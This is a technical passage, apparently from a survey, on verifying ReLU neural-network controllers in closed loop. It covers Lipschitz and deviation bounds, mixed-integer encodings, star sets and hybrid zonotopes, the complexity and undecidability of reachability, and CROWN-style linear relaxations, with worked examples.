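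A factor that holds only near the nominal trajectory can be smaller still, as with a regional Lipschitz constant. At each step, it is enough to take the largest ‖A + BH‖ over the regions that intersect the ball of radius b(t) around x̄(t). In the undisturbed example, this gives a factor of 0.5, and the bound equals the largest actual deviation.

### Choosing a norm

Even the combined factor can exceed 1 for a stable loop. Suppose that in one region

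A + BH = M₁ = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5]

with a semicolon between the rows. Repeated application of M₁ shrinks every vector to zero in the end, but the second entry feeds strongly into the first, and the largest-entry norm of M₁ is 2.5. A starting deviation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 954 after ten steps.

A *weighted norm* counts some entries more heavily than others. If the length of a vector is the larger of |x₁| and 10|x₂|, the norm of M₁ falls to 0.7. A starting deviation of 0.1 in each entry now has length 1, so the bound starts ten times larger, but it shrinks to 0.028 after ten steps. The dual norm in the margin test becomes |c₁| + |c₂|/10.

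Reweighting individual entries is not always enough to get a factor below 1. In the rocket model that Habeeb and colleagues tested, the thrust changes the velocity at once but the height only one step later. Two trajectories with the same velocity and different heights therefore keep their height gap for one step under any controller, so a norm that only reweights height and velocity can't give a factor below 1. A norm that mixes the two, such as the square root of zᵀPz for a suitable matrix P, can give such a factor.

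As with the matrix P in the previous section, the same norm has to work in every region. If each region had its own, the bound would have to be converted at every crossing, and each conversion could multiply it by a constant. Suppose the plant has two control inputs and another region has the matrix M₂ = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]. Like M₁, M₂ eventually shrinks every vector when applied repeatedly on its own. But alternating the two matrices stretches some vectors by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. No single norm can therefore be below 1 for both matrices, because it would then be below 1 for their product too. The actual system may still be safe, since its trajectories may never alternate between those two regions, but a single growth factor cannot take this into account.

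Uncertain plants raise the same problem. In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022), the plant matrices can vary within a known family. The analysis uses the largest entry of Fx, where F is a fixed matrix. A reference controller shrinks this function by a factor λ < 1 at each step for every plant in the family. The function measures how far the state is from the origin, not how far apart two trajectories are, so by itself it gives no deviation bound when the controller is only piecewise affine.

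### Computing the constants exactly

A network can have too many regions to list, so finding the largest local gain requires a search that skips most of them. A *mixed-integer program* is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, each neuron has one such variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive.

Let z be a neuron's value before activation, and suppose that z always lies between known numbers z_min < 0 and z_max > 0. Then y = max(0, z) holds exactly when some δ in {0, 1} satisfies

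y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z_max δ, y ≤ z − z_min(1 − δ)

The second and fourth conditions force y = z when δ = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when δ = 0. Schwan and colleagues note that tighter values of z_min and z_max can speed up the search because the solver can discard more combinations early.

Fabiani and Goulart add variables for the local gain H = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Each δ in this product either keeps a row or sets it to zero, which linear inequalities can express. A few more 0–1 variables select the row or column that determines the norm of H, and maximising that norm gives the network's exact Lipschitz constant. This works when the norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry or the sum of its absolute entries, but not for the Euclidean norm, which linear inequalities and 0–1 variables cannot express exactly. Since A + BH depends linearly on H, the same construction can maximise ‖A +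 BH‖.

The result is exact only if the network is in *general position*, which roughly means that neurons do not switch at the same place by coincidence. The running example is not in general position, because both of its neurons switch at x = 0. A program that accepts either value of δ at that point would also allow "both active" and "neither active", and would return 1.0 instead of 0.6 for the network and 1.1 instead of 0.7 for the closed loop. These are still valid upper bounds, but looser. Almost every network is in general position, and a small change to one bias would put this one in general position too.

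### Measuring the error against a reference controller

Engineers often train a network to imitate a slower controller they already trust. A common choice is *model predictive control* (MPC), which solves an optimisation problem over the next few steps, applies the first input of the solution, and repeats this at the next step. For a linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the MPC controller is piecewise affine too. The network's error, which is the difference between its output and the MPC controller's, acts like a disturbance of at most ‖B‖ times the error's largest value, as when one network replaces another. A deviation bound can therefore use the growth factor of the reference loop.

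Fabiani and Goulart use mixed-integer programs to compute the largest error over all permitted states and the Lipschitz constant of the error. If the largest error is below one threshold, trajectories from a known set respect the state limits and converge to a neighbourhood of the origin. If the Lipschitz constant near the origin is also below a second threshold, these trajectories converge to the origin.

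They tested this on chains of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers, with up to eight state variables and three inputs. The networks had about 40 to 70 neurons. In all six cases the largest error was below its threshold, and computing it on a laptop took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. The computing time depended only weakly on the number of state variables but rose steeply with the number of inputs. The Lipschitz condition held in only four of the six cases. In the other two, the constants were 1.49 and 0.8, well above their thresholds of 0.14 and 0.1, yet in simulations from 1,000 starting states both networks performed almost exactly like the MPC controller.

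A reference controller can also include a margin for the network's error from the start. Schwan and colleagues designed an MPC controller for a power converter that keeps current and voltage within their limits even if a disturbance shifts the converter's input by up to 0.1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate this controller and computed that its largest error is 0.073. Since this is below 0.1, the network also keeps the converter within its limits, and the proof needs no Lipschitz constant for the network.

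### Lipschitz conditions and direct verification

The condition on the Lipschitz constant of the error is hard to meet because a small error can have a steep slope. An error that rises by 0.001 over a distance of 0.001 has a slope of 1, even if the error itself is harmless. Schwan and colleagues expect this problem to be worst for networks with more neurons than necessary.

One experiment compared the two conditions of Fabiani and Goulart with a direct check that uses no Lipschitz constant. The plant was a double integrator, in which the state is the position and velocity of a point and the controller sets its acceleration. Networks of many sizes were trained on 1,000 samples of a model predictive controller (MPC).

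For this plant, a largest error below 0.1673 proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the origin, and sufficiently large networks achieved this. Proving convergence to the origin itself required an error below 0.0010 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. No network had an error that small, and the Lipschitz constants were generally too large by orders of magnitude.

The direct check searches every state in a set for one where a step under the network fails to reduce the optimal MPC cost by a required amount. If no such state exists, the cost falls along every trajectory that stays in the set, and the system converges to the origin from a region around it. The check succeeded for most networks, including very small ones for which the Lipschitz approach could not even prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the origin. It failed for some networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and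 Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to chance in training.

The direct check keeps the plant and the network in one optimisation problem, so their opposing effects can cancel, as they do in A + BH. However, its objective is quadratic, which usually makes a mixed-integer program harder to solve. In a separate timing experiment, computing the largest error was faster for small networks, but the time it took grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and the direct check was faster for larger networks. The comparison concerns stability rather than avoiding a given unsafe set, so it is only indirect evidence about the margin test.

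Some of the looseness comes from the stability analysis rather than the network's constants. In *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, Li and You (2026) replace a single Lipschitz constant for the MPC cost with one that depends on the state, since the cost is much flatter near the origin than far away. They prove that the system converges to a set whose size is proportional to the largest error, whereas an earlier analysis gave a size proportional to the square root of that error. Making the error 100 times smaller therefore makes the guaranteed set 100 times smaller instead of 10. They also let the permitted error grow with distance from the origin, so the network has to be most accurate near the origin.

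### The Keep-Close method

The nominal trajectory need not come from the same controller. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare an uncertain plant under a network π with a trusted linear model under an ideal controller π\*. Both start from the same state. If x is the real state and x̂ the state of the reference model, the difference between the two control inputs splits into two parts:

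π(x) − π\*(x̂) = [π(x̂) − π\*(x̂)] + [π(x) − π(x̂)]

The first part is the training error at the reference state. The second is the change in the network's output, which by the mean value theorem equals the network's derivative Λ at some point between x̂ and x, times the deviation. The matrix A + BΛ then governs the deviation, and it again combines the plant and the controller.

They describe the remaining uncertainties, such as neglected nonlinear forces, by *integral quadratic constraints*, which are inequalities that the input and output of the uncertain part must satisfy over time, for instance because its graph lies between two straight lines. Solving a set of matrix inequalities then yields two possible bounds, both relative to the size of the reference signals: γ limits the size of the deviation integrated over time, and σ limits its peak.

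For a single-joint robot arm and a network of 13 hidden neurons, the method gave γ = 0.040. For a simulated Mars lander and a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons, γ was between 0.10 and 0.20 for the position coordinates and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the velocities.

The margin test needs a limit on the deviation at each moment, and γ does not provide one. A deviation of 1 that lasts 0.0001 seconds has an integrated size (the square root of the integral of its square) of only 0.01, but it could carry the system into an unsafe state. Zenati and Aouf use γ to draw a band around the reference path and treat the band as a limit at every moment, which does not follow. The peak bound σ would justify such a band, but the figures they give for both case studies are values of γ.

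A valid band proves safety only if it does not overlap the unsafe set. Both lander descents plotted against the predicted region remain inside it, but one is a failed landing.

The method also does not yet cover the systems considered here. It works in continuous time and leaves out the effects of sampling, and the mean value theorem requires a network that is differentiable everywhere, which excludes ReLU networks. For a ReLU network, the weighted average of local gains along the segment could replace Λ. Zenati and Aouf suggest extending the method with models that switch between regions, but leave this to future work.

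## Can the set of reachable states be computed exactly?

The set of reachable states can be computed exactly for any fixed number of steps if the plant is piecewise affine and the controller is a ReLU network. The closed-loop map is then affine on each of finitely many polytopic regions. If the initial set is a polytope, the boundaries of these regions cut it into smaller polytopes, and the map takes each of them to another polytope. The same happens at every later step, so the reachable set is always a finite union of polytopes. A computer can list them, but the list can become very long.

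### Cutting the set at each neuron

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, push a polytope of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Take a layer with weight matrix W, bias vector θ and n neurons. It has 2^n activation patterns, and a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros encodes each of them. For every pattern, the procedure does the following:

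1. Keep only the inputs v that produce this pattern, which are those with D(Wv + θ) ≥ 0 and (I − D)(Wv + θ) ≤ 0.
2. If any inputs remain, map them to D(Wv + θ).
3. Add the resulting polytope to the union.

Each polytope in the union then enters the next layer. An affine output layer needs no cutting. (The final formula of Xiang and colleagues omits the D in the second step, which would let inactive neurons pass on negative values. An earlier line of their proof includes it.)

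Trying all 2^n patterns is wasteful because most of them give an empty set. The verification tool NNV (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) instead processes the neurons one at a time and cuts a piece only if the neuron's z takes both signs on it. Suppose the running example starts from [−0.2, 0.4]. The first neuron has z = x, so it cuts the interval at zero. The second has z = −x, which keeps one sign on each piece, so it makes no further cut. The result is two pieces instead of four. The controls are [−0.24, 0] on the positive piece and [0, 0.08] on the negative piece.

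### Keeping each state with its control

The plant step computes Ax + Bu, where u must be the control the network computes from the same x. In the example just given, pairing each x with its own u maps the two halves to [0, 0.2] and [−0.14, 0]. Adding every possible 1.1x to every possible u gives [−0.46, 0.52] instead.

Xiang and colleagues (2018) define the next set as all values of Ax + Bπ(x) for x in the current set. This definition is exact, but their network subroutine returns only the set of possible controls, without recording which states produce them. The program must therefore combine every state with every control, including pairs the controller never produces. Xiang and colleagues call the output exact, but the closed-loop result is an estimate, even before any deliberate simplification. Tran and colleagues, who include three of the four 2018 authors, later wrote that propagating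 polyhedra through a closed loop can make the computed set very conservative. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) likewise describes adding the two sets as a conservative over-approximation.

The loss is large even in one dimension. Here is the running example from its usual initial set [0.9, 1.1], with the control set computed exactly at every step in both columns:

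| Step | State and control paired | State and control unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.450, 0.550] | [0.330, 0.670] |
| 2 | [0.225, 0.275] | [−0.039, 0.539] |
| 3 | [0.113, 0.138] | [−0.366, 0.609] |
| 4 | [0.056, 0.069] | [−0.768, 0.816] |
| 5 | [0.028, 0.034] | [−1.334, 1.205] |
| 6 | [0.014, 0.017] | [−2.191, 1.859] |

The unpaired set reaches the unsafe states x ≥ 1.5 at step 6, the same step at which the deviation bound with q = 1.7 failed. Both calculations fail because they do not account for the control counteracting the plant.

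Describing the state and the control with the same variables solves the problem. A *star set* writes every state in a piece as x = c + Vα, where α ranges over a polytope. On one linear region the control is affine in x, so it can be written as u = c′ + V′α with the same α. The next state is then

Ax + Bu = (Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α

and the opposing effects cancel inside the matrix AV + BV′. Each cut adds one inequality on α. If the plant itself is piecewise affine, with a rule that depends on x and u, each piece also has to be cut along the boundaries between the plant's rules. (Xiang and colleagues avoid this because their plant switches rules at known times.)

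Star sets are also faster than ordinary polyhedra, whose affine maps are slow to compute. Tran and colleagues found that the polyhedron method timed out on most of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, whereas the exact star method settled one property for all 45 in 1,371 seconds.

An exact set can also prove a system unsafe. If a piece of the set overlaps the unsafe set, the values of α in the overlap identify the starting states that lead there. Tran and colleagues report that an adaptive cruise control system with a linear plant is unsafe if the car ahead brakes from less than 27 metres per second, and that the exact method can construct the complete set of starting states that violate the safe distance.

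### How fast the pieces multiply

A network with N hidden neurons can cut a set into at most 2^N pieces in one step. Each piece can split again in the next step, so there can be at most 2^(tN) pieces after t steps.

The real number is much lower because many patterns are geometrically impossible. The test system of Xiang and colleagues has two state variables and four hidden neurons, and each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. Four lines divide a plane into at most 11 parts, so at least 5 of the 16 patterns never occur. Even so, if each piece can split into 11 at every step, there could be about 26 billion pieces after ten steps.

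Xiang and colleagues therefore replace the union at each step by its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This leaves one polytope per step but adds states that the system cannot reach. Using these hulls, they prove their test system safe for five steps. For ten steps the result is undecided, although none of 400 simulated trajectories enters the unsafe set.

Trained networks often produce far fewer pieces than the limits allow. In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) trained a network with two inputs and 40 neurons to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂). Only 829 of its roughly 1.1 trillion possible activation patterns occur.

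### One mixed-integer program for all pieces

A verifier can check whether any piece touches the unsafe set without listing the pieces, because the mixed-integer constraints used to compute the exact Lipschitz constant can describe them all at once.

For one neuron, those constraints used two known numbers, z_min and z_max. If |z| never exceeds a known number M, then −M and M can take their places. The conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z stay as they are, and the two upper limits become

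y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ z + M(1 − δ)

This is the *big-M* form. The 0–1 variable δ determines which of the upper bounds y ≤ 0 and y ≤ z applies, and adding M to the other loosens it so that it has no effect.

M must be large enough for the values z can take. If M is 1 and z can be 2, the constraints require both y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1. No y satisfies both, so the analysis omits that state and a "proof" of safety could miss a real danger. If M is much too large, the proof is still correct but the search is slow, because solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. At z = 0, this allows y to be as large as M/2 when its true value is 0.

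*Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2024) extends the constraints to whole trajectories. Its networks use *maxout* neurons, which output the largest of several affine functions and include ReLU as a special case. The plant has s affine rules, each valid on its own polytope of states and controls. At every step, s further 0–1 variables that add up to 1 select the rule, and big-M constraints switch off the other rules. The same variable x(t) appears in the constraints for the network and the plant, so they pair each state only with the control the network computes for it.

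Maximising vᵀx(t) under these constraints gives the exact extent of the reachable set at step t in the direction v. If the unsafe set is a half-space cᵀx ≥ d, the system is safe at step t exactly when the maximum of cᵀx(t) is below d. In the running example, the maximum of x(6) is 0.017, whereas the unpaired calculation gave 1.859. If the unsafe set is a polytope, the verifier adds the polytope's inequalities to the constraints on x(t) and checks whether any solution remains.

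Solving the program for several directions gives an outer polytope that touches the reachable set on every face. With only the coordinate directions, this polytope is a box. It gives the exact range of each state variable, but the system may be unable to reach its corners.

Each further step adds another copy of all the constraints. Teichrib and Schulze Darup test a plant with two state variables and four rules, controlled by a network with three layers of three neurons. A single program covering 81 steps would need 324 0–1 variables for the plant's rules alone. They instead compute a box for one step, use it as the initial set for the next, and repeat this 81 times. Every program stays small, but the unreachable corners of each box enter the next calculation, so the final box is only an outer approximation. They use this final box to find an invariant set.

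### Hybrid zonotopes

A mixed-integer program is solved separately for each question, whereas a hybrid zonotope stores similar constraints as a set that a computer can map, intersect and reuse.

A *zonotope* is the set of all points c + Gξ, where every entry of the vector ξ ranges from −1 to 1. The point c is its centre, and the columns of G are its *generators*. Requiring ξ to also satisfy linear equations Aξ = b gives a *constrained zonotope*, which can represent any bounded polytope. In a *hybrid zonotope*, some entries of ξ can only be −1 or 1, and the columns of G that multiply them are *binary generators*. For example, 2ξ₁ + ξ₂ with ξ₁ in {−1, 1} and ξ₂ in [−1, 1] describes two separate intervals, [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. With n_b binary generators, the set is a union of up to 2^(n_b) polytopes.

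Ortiz and colleagues start from the graph of one ReLU, the set of points (z, max(0, z)) with |z| ≤ a. This bent line is the intersection of a parallelogram with the union of two shifted copies of that parallelogram. Written as a hybrid zonotope, the graph has four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations. Connecting the layers adds one more equation per neuron, so a network with N neurons needs 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) points out that the representation is exact only if a is large enough, which parallels the condition on M.

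The resulting set F contains the pair (x, π(x)) for every x in the chosen range. To compute one step of a linear plant, the computer intersects F with the current reachable set, which removes all pairs whose x is not reachable, and applies Ax + Bu to the remaining pairs. The pairing is exact because F stores each state x with its own control input u = π(x). The same F is used at every step.

Each step adds 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N + n equations, where n is the number of state variables, so the description of the exact set grows linearly with the number of steps. Ortiz and colleagues apply this method to a double integrator controlled by a network with 12 neurons, starting from a box. By these counts, the set after five steps has 242 continuous generators, 60 binary generators and 190 equations. The 60 binary generators allow about 10^18 combinations of values,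 but only eight satisfy the equations, each corresponding to a different sequence of linear control laws.

The size of the description depends on the construction method. Zhang and Xu's 2022 method obtains the same kind of exact set by repeatedly cutting and rejoining pieces, and in the worst case the number of binary generators grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For piecewise-affine plants, *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) gives a construction whose memory use grows linearly with the number of steps, whereas memory use with an older model of such plants generally grows with the square of that number.

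Even when a hybrid zonotope has a short description, checking whether it is empty or overlaps an unsafe set requires solving a mixed-integer program, and the solver may have to search exponentially many combinations. For this reason, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the method so far scales only to small networks.

One way to shorten the search is to use fewer binary generators. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use one only for each undecided neuron, meaning one whose z can take both signs on the set in question. They test this on two carts joined by springs and dampers, with networks of 4 and 8 ReLU units modelling the plant and the controller. The numbers of undecided neurons for steps 2 to 5 are 3, 5, 6 and 9.

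The user can also cap the number of binary generators. The method then keeps the exact form of the neurons with the widest ranges around zero and encloses the graph of each remaining neuron in a triangle. Raising the cap never enlarges the computed set, and in the cart example a cap of nine makes it exact. The same encoding works backwards from an unsafe set.

### Why a single pass through the network is already hard

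No encoding is likely to avoid the exponential search for every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input in one polytope to an output in another is NP-complete. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit this result to Katz and colleagues and note that Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof.

"NP" means that a yes answer can be checked quickly with the right hint. Here the hint is an activation pattern, because fixing the pattern reduces the problem to one linear program. "Complete" means that every other problem with quickly checkable answers can be translated into this one. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all those problems quickly too, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

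Deciding whether some input makes all of a ReLU network's outputs zero is NP-hard, because such a network can encode 3-SAT. This NP-complete problem asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has three parts joined by "or". Let each network input x lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. The condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) = 0, which fails only when x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1. A network can compute the left-hand sides of all these equations as its outputs, and some input makes them all zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

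In this translation, the number of inputs grows with the puzzle. Exact computation can be faster if the number of state variables n is fixed. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) analyzes networks that take maximums of minimums of N affine functions. For a linear plant and fixed n, computing the exact one-step reachable set takes polynomial time in the size of the network. The bound on the number of polytopes is proportional to N^(2n), so doubling N multiplies the bound by 16 with two state variables and by 4,096 with six.

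### Why no algorithm covers every horizon

All these methods need a fixed horizon. Without one, no algorithm, even with unlimited time and memory, can correctly decide for every ReLU network whether the system ever reaches an unsafe state. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a network that runs computer programs.

The computer is a *two-counter machine*, which stores two whole numbers, c₀ and c₁, and the number p of the current program line. Each line contains one of four instructions: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter unless it is already zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Unless it jumps or stops, the machine continues with the next line. It has long been known that no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

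The control system's state is (c₀, c₁, p), and the network must compute the machine's next state from it.

To find the current line, the network computes a number aᵢ for each line i that is 1 if p = i and 0 otherwise. When p and i are whole numbers, aᵢ = ReLU(ReLU(p − i + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − i)).

Each line except the last has a block of neurons that carries out its instruction. A block for "add 1 to c₀" outputs c₀ + aᵢ and p + aᵢ, and a block for "subtract 1" outputs ReLU(c₀ − aᵢ) and p + aᵢ. A block for "jump to line j if c₀ is zero" leaves the counters unchanged and outputs p + aᵢ + (j − i − 1) ReLU(aᵢ − c₀). Each block returns its input unchanged when aᵢ = 0.

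A program with k lines, ending in "stop", has k − 1 blocks. At each step before "stop", one block performs an instruction and the other k − 2 return copies of the input, so the next state is the sum of all the outputs minus k − 2 copies of the input. At "stop", all k − 1 blocks return copies of the input, so the same calculation leaves the state unchanged.

For example, a program might add 1 to c₀ at line 0, jump from line 1 to line 0 if c₁ is zero, and stop at line 2. In the state (1, 0, 1), the block for line 0 is idle and returns (1, 0, 1), while the block for line 1 returns (1, 0, 0). Their sum is (2, 0, 1), and subtracting the input gives (1, 0, 0), the correct next state. This program never stops, and c₀ grows without bound.

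The plant is linear, with A = 0 and B equal to the identity matrix, so each new state equals the control input, x(t+1) = u(t). Starting from (0, 0, 0), the loop reaches a state with p = k − 1 exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such loops would also decide which programs stop, which is impossible.

This result holds even when there is only one starting state, the weights are whole numbers, and the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Only the width of the layers depends on the program. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a version with a single wide hidden layer. It needs more inputs, and it performs one instruction every seven passes through the loop.

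The problem remains undecidable even if the state is bounded, as a physical state is, and cannot grow forever like the counters. This is because a number between 0 and 1 can store any amount of information in its digits. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an older undecidability proof by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose activation function is a ReLU cut off at 1.

### What can still be decided

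Reachability is nevertheless *semi-decidable* for suitable plants, meaning that some procedure always finds an unsafe trajectory if there is one but may run forever if there is none. The procedure computes the exact reachable set at each step in turn, starting from step 0, and stops when one overlaps the unsafe set. Simulation would be enough for a single starting state, but with infinitely many the procedure must use exact sets, because an outer approximation could overlap the unsafe set even when no reachable state is unsafe.

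Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for every plant whose behaviour a certain kind of finite automaton can check by reading numbers digit by digit. These include linear plants and plants that switch between finitely many affine rules, as long as all coefficients are rational.

No corresponding procedure can confirm the safety of every safe system. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search for an unsafe trajectory. One of the two would always finish, which would make the problem decidable after all.

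With a fixed horizon, the search ends after the last step and always gives an answer. NP-completeness means only that the worst cases probably take exponential time, and a particular network may have few feasible patterns, like the eight in the double-integrator example. Undecidability means that no single method can succeed on every safe system, but it still allows proofs about particular systems for all future time. The loop corresponding to the stopping program "add 1 to c₀, then stop" is easy to analyse completely, and for many practical systems an invariant set provides such a proof.

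## How do linear bounds on the network give fast outer approximations?

Exact methods split a set wherever a neuron switches, so the number of pieces can grow quickly. A much faster approach keeps one set per step and bounds the network's output below and above by two affine functions of the state. This pair of functions is called a *linear relaxation*. For a linear plant, it gives an outer approximation of the next reachable set in time polynomial in the size of the network.

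### Interval bounds on the control

The crudest bound on a network is an interval for each output. A verifier computes it by passing ranges through the layers. The largest possible value of a weighted sum is found by using the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

Adding such an interval to the plant term combines every state with every control, so the unpaired calculation in the running example widened the initial set [0.9, 1.1] to [0.33, 0.67] instead of narrowing it to [0.45, 0.55]. The upper end, 0.67, comes from combining the largest state, 1.1, with the weakest braking, −0.54, which the network applies only at the smallest state, 0.9.

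The loss is worse on a larger set. On [−1, 1] the controls lie in [−0.6, 0.4], and the sum is [−1.7, 1.5], which touches the unsafe set although the true image is [−0.7, 0.5]. Bounding the control by functions of the state, instead of by two constants, keeps some of the link between each state and its control.

### Two lines around one ReLU

A neuron computes y = max(0, z), where z lies between z_min and z_max. If this range does not cross zero, the neuron is either always active or always inactive, and a single line describes it exactly. Only an undecided neuron, with z_min < 0 < z_max, needs different lines for its lower and upper bounds.

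The graph of the ReLU bends upwards, so the straight line joining its two end points never lies below it. This gives the upper bound

y ≤ z_max (z − z_min) / (z_max − z_min)

Any other line that stays above the graph is at least as high over the whole range, so there is no reason to use a different one.

Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound y ≥ αz. The bound is exact where the neuron is inactive if α = 0 and where it is active if α = 1, but no single slope makes it exact in both regions.

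*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lower line's slope α to minimize the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is αz_min²/2 on the negative side plus (1 − α)z_max²/2 on the positive side. The total is linear in α, so the minimum is at α = 1 if z_max ≥ |z_min| and at α = 0 otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

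A linear program could use both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, which together with an upper line enclose the ReLU in a triangle. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) classifies CROWN as a greedy way to solve this program. CROWN keeps only one lower line per neuron, which can loosen the bound but makes a solver unnecessary.

### Carrying the lines back through the layers

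Suppose the network has two hidden layers and one output, u = W₃y₂ + b₃, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the hidden layers. CROWN finds an upper bound on u by working from the output back to the input:

1. Replace each neuron in y₂ by its upper line if its weight in W₃ is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
2. The bound is now an affine function of the values before activation. Substitute W₂y₁ + b₂ for them and collect the weights on each neuron in y₁.
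3. Treat y₁ in the same way, using the signs of the collected weights, and substitute W₁x + b₁.

What remains is an affine function of x that is never below u on the given set. Exchanging upper and lower lines gives the lower bound. In both cases the matrix that multiplies x has the form

K = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

which is the formula for the local gain, except that the diagonal entries of D₁ and D₂ are now slopes between 0 and 1. If the set contains no undecided neuron, every slope is 0 or 1 and both bounds equal the network's own affine function.

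The order of the steps matters because weights can cancel when they are collected. If a neuron reaches the output along two paths with weights 1 and −1, its total weight is zero and it drops out, whereas interval bounds would count its range twice.

Every line depends on z_min and z_max, so the verifier must first bound each hidden layer. CROWN does this with the same backward pass, treating each layer in turn as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They note that Reluplex, an exact solver, could take several hours on 300 neurons.

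Their experiments computed how much an image can change before an image classifier's answer might change. On two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, choosing slopes by area certified the answer against changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took roughly twice as long. The same backward pass works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, using different bounding lines.

### Adding the plant

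The closed-loop step that Everett and colleagues derived in 2021 encloses the next reachable set in a polytope whose facet directions the user chooses beforehand. Let the row vector a be one of these directions. The facet's position is an upper bound on

a x(t+1) = aAx + aBu

where x is the current state. The control enters only through aB, which has one entry per control input. If an entry is positive, a larger control moves the state further in the direction a, so the worst case is the upper control bound. If it is negative, the worst case is the lower one. Choosing a bound for each input in this way gives an affine function K_a x + k_a, and for every x in the current set

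a x(t+1) ≤ a(A + BK_a)x + aBk_a

The plant and the network again share one matrix, A + BK_a, so their opposing effects can cancel.

For example, let the state be a position and a velocity, with B = (0.5, 1). For the next position, a = (1, 0) and aB = 0.5, so the largest value uses the upper control bound. For the next position minus the next velocity, a = (1, −1) and aB = −0.5, so the largest value uses the lower bound.

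The right-hand side is affine in x. Maximising it over a polytope is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. If the current set is a box with centre x̄ and half-widths ε₁, ε₂ and so on, even this is unnecessary. Writing m for the row a(A + BK_a), the maximum of mx is

m x̄ + |m₁|ε₁ + |m₂|ε₂ + …

This is the dual-norm formula from the margin test, with a separate radius for each entry, and similar formulas exist for other kinds of ball. Repeating the calculation for every facet gives the new set. The verifier then relaxes the network again on that set and continues with the next step.

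Noise adds to the bound in the same way. If the sensor reports the state plus an error of at most 0.01, the relaxation has to hold on a slightly wider set of network inputs, and the error enters the bound through K_a. In the running example on [−1, 1], with both lower slopes equal to 1, the upper limit on the next state rises from 0.5 to 0.510. The true maximum is 0.506. For noise in the plant, the worst case is the upper or lower noise limit for each state variable, depending on the sign of the matching entry of a. (The formula that Everett and colleagues print uses the sign of aB instead, which can pick the wrong limit when B is negative.)

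Actuators have limits, and clipping the control to those limits is not an affine operation. Hu, Fazlyab and others showed in 2020 that two extra ReLU layers reproduce the clipping exactly. The added neurons also need linear relaxations, which can loosen the bound. The lower line of each relaxation should have slope 0, since otherwise the bounds on the control could exceed the actuator limits.

### The running example on [−1, 1]

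On [0.9, 1.1] neither neuron is undecided, so the relaxation is exact and the closed-loop step returns [0.45, 0.55]. On [−1, 1] both neurons are undecided. With y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x), the lines are

α₁x ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x, −α₂x ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x

The control is u = −0.6y₁ + 0.4y₂. Its upper bound therefore takes the lower line for y₁ and the upper line for y₂, and its lower bound does the opposite:

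−0.3 − (0.3 + 0.4α₂)x ≤ u ≤ 0.2 − (0.2 + 0.6α₁)x

Adding 1.1x gives

−0.3 + (0.8 − 0.4α₂)x ≤ x(t+1) ≤ 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.6α₁)x

Both coefficients of x are positive for every permitted slope, so the upper bound is largest at x = 1 and the lower bound smallest at x = −1. The next state therefore lies in

[−1.1 + 0.4α₂, 1.1 − 0.6α₁]

With both slopes at 0 this is [−1.1, 1.1], and with both at 1 it is [−0.7, 0.5], the exact image.

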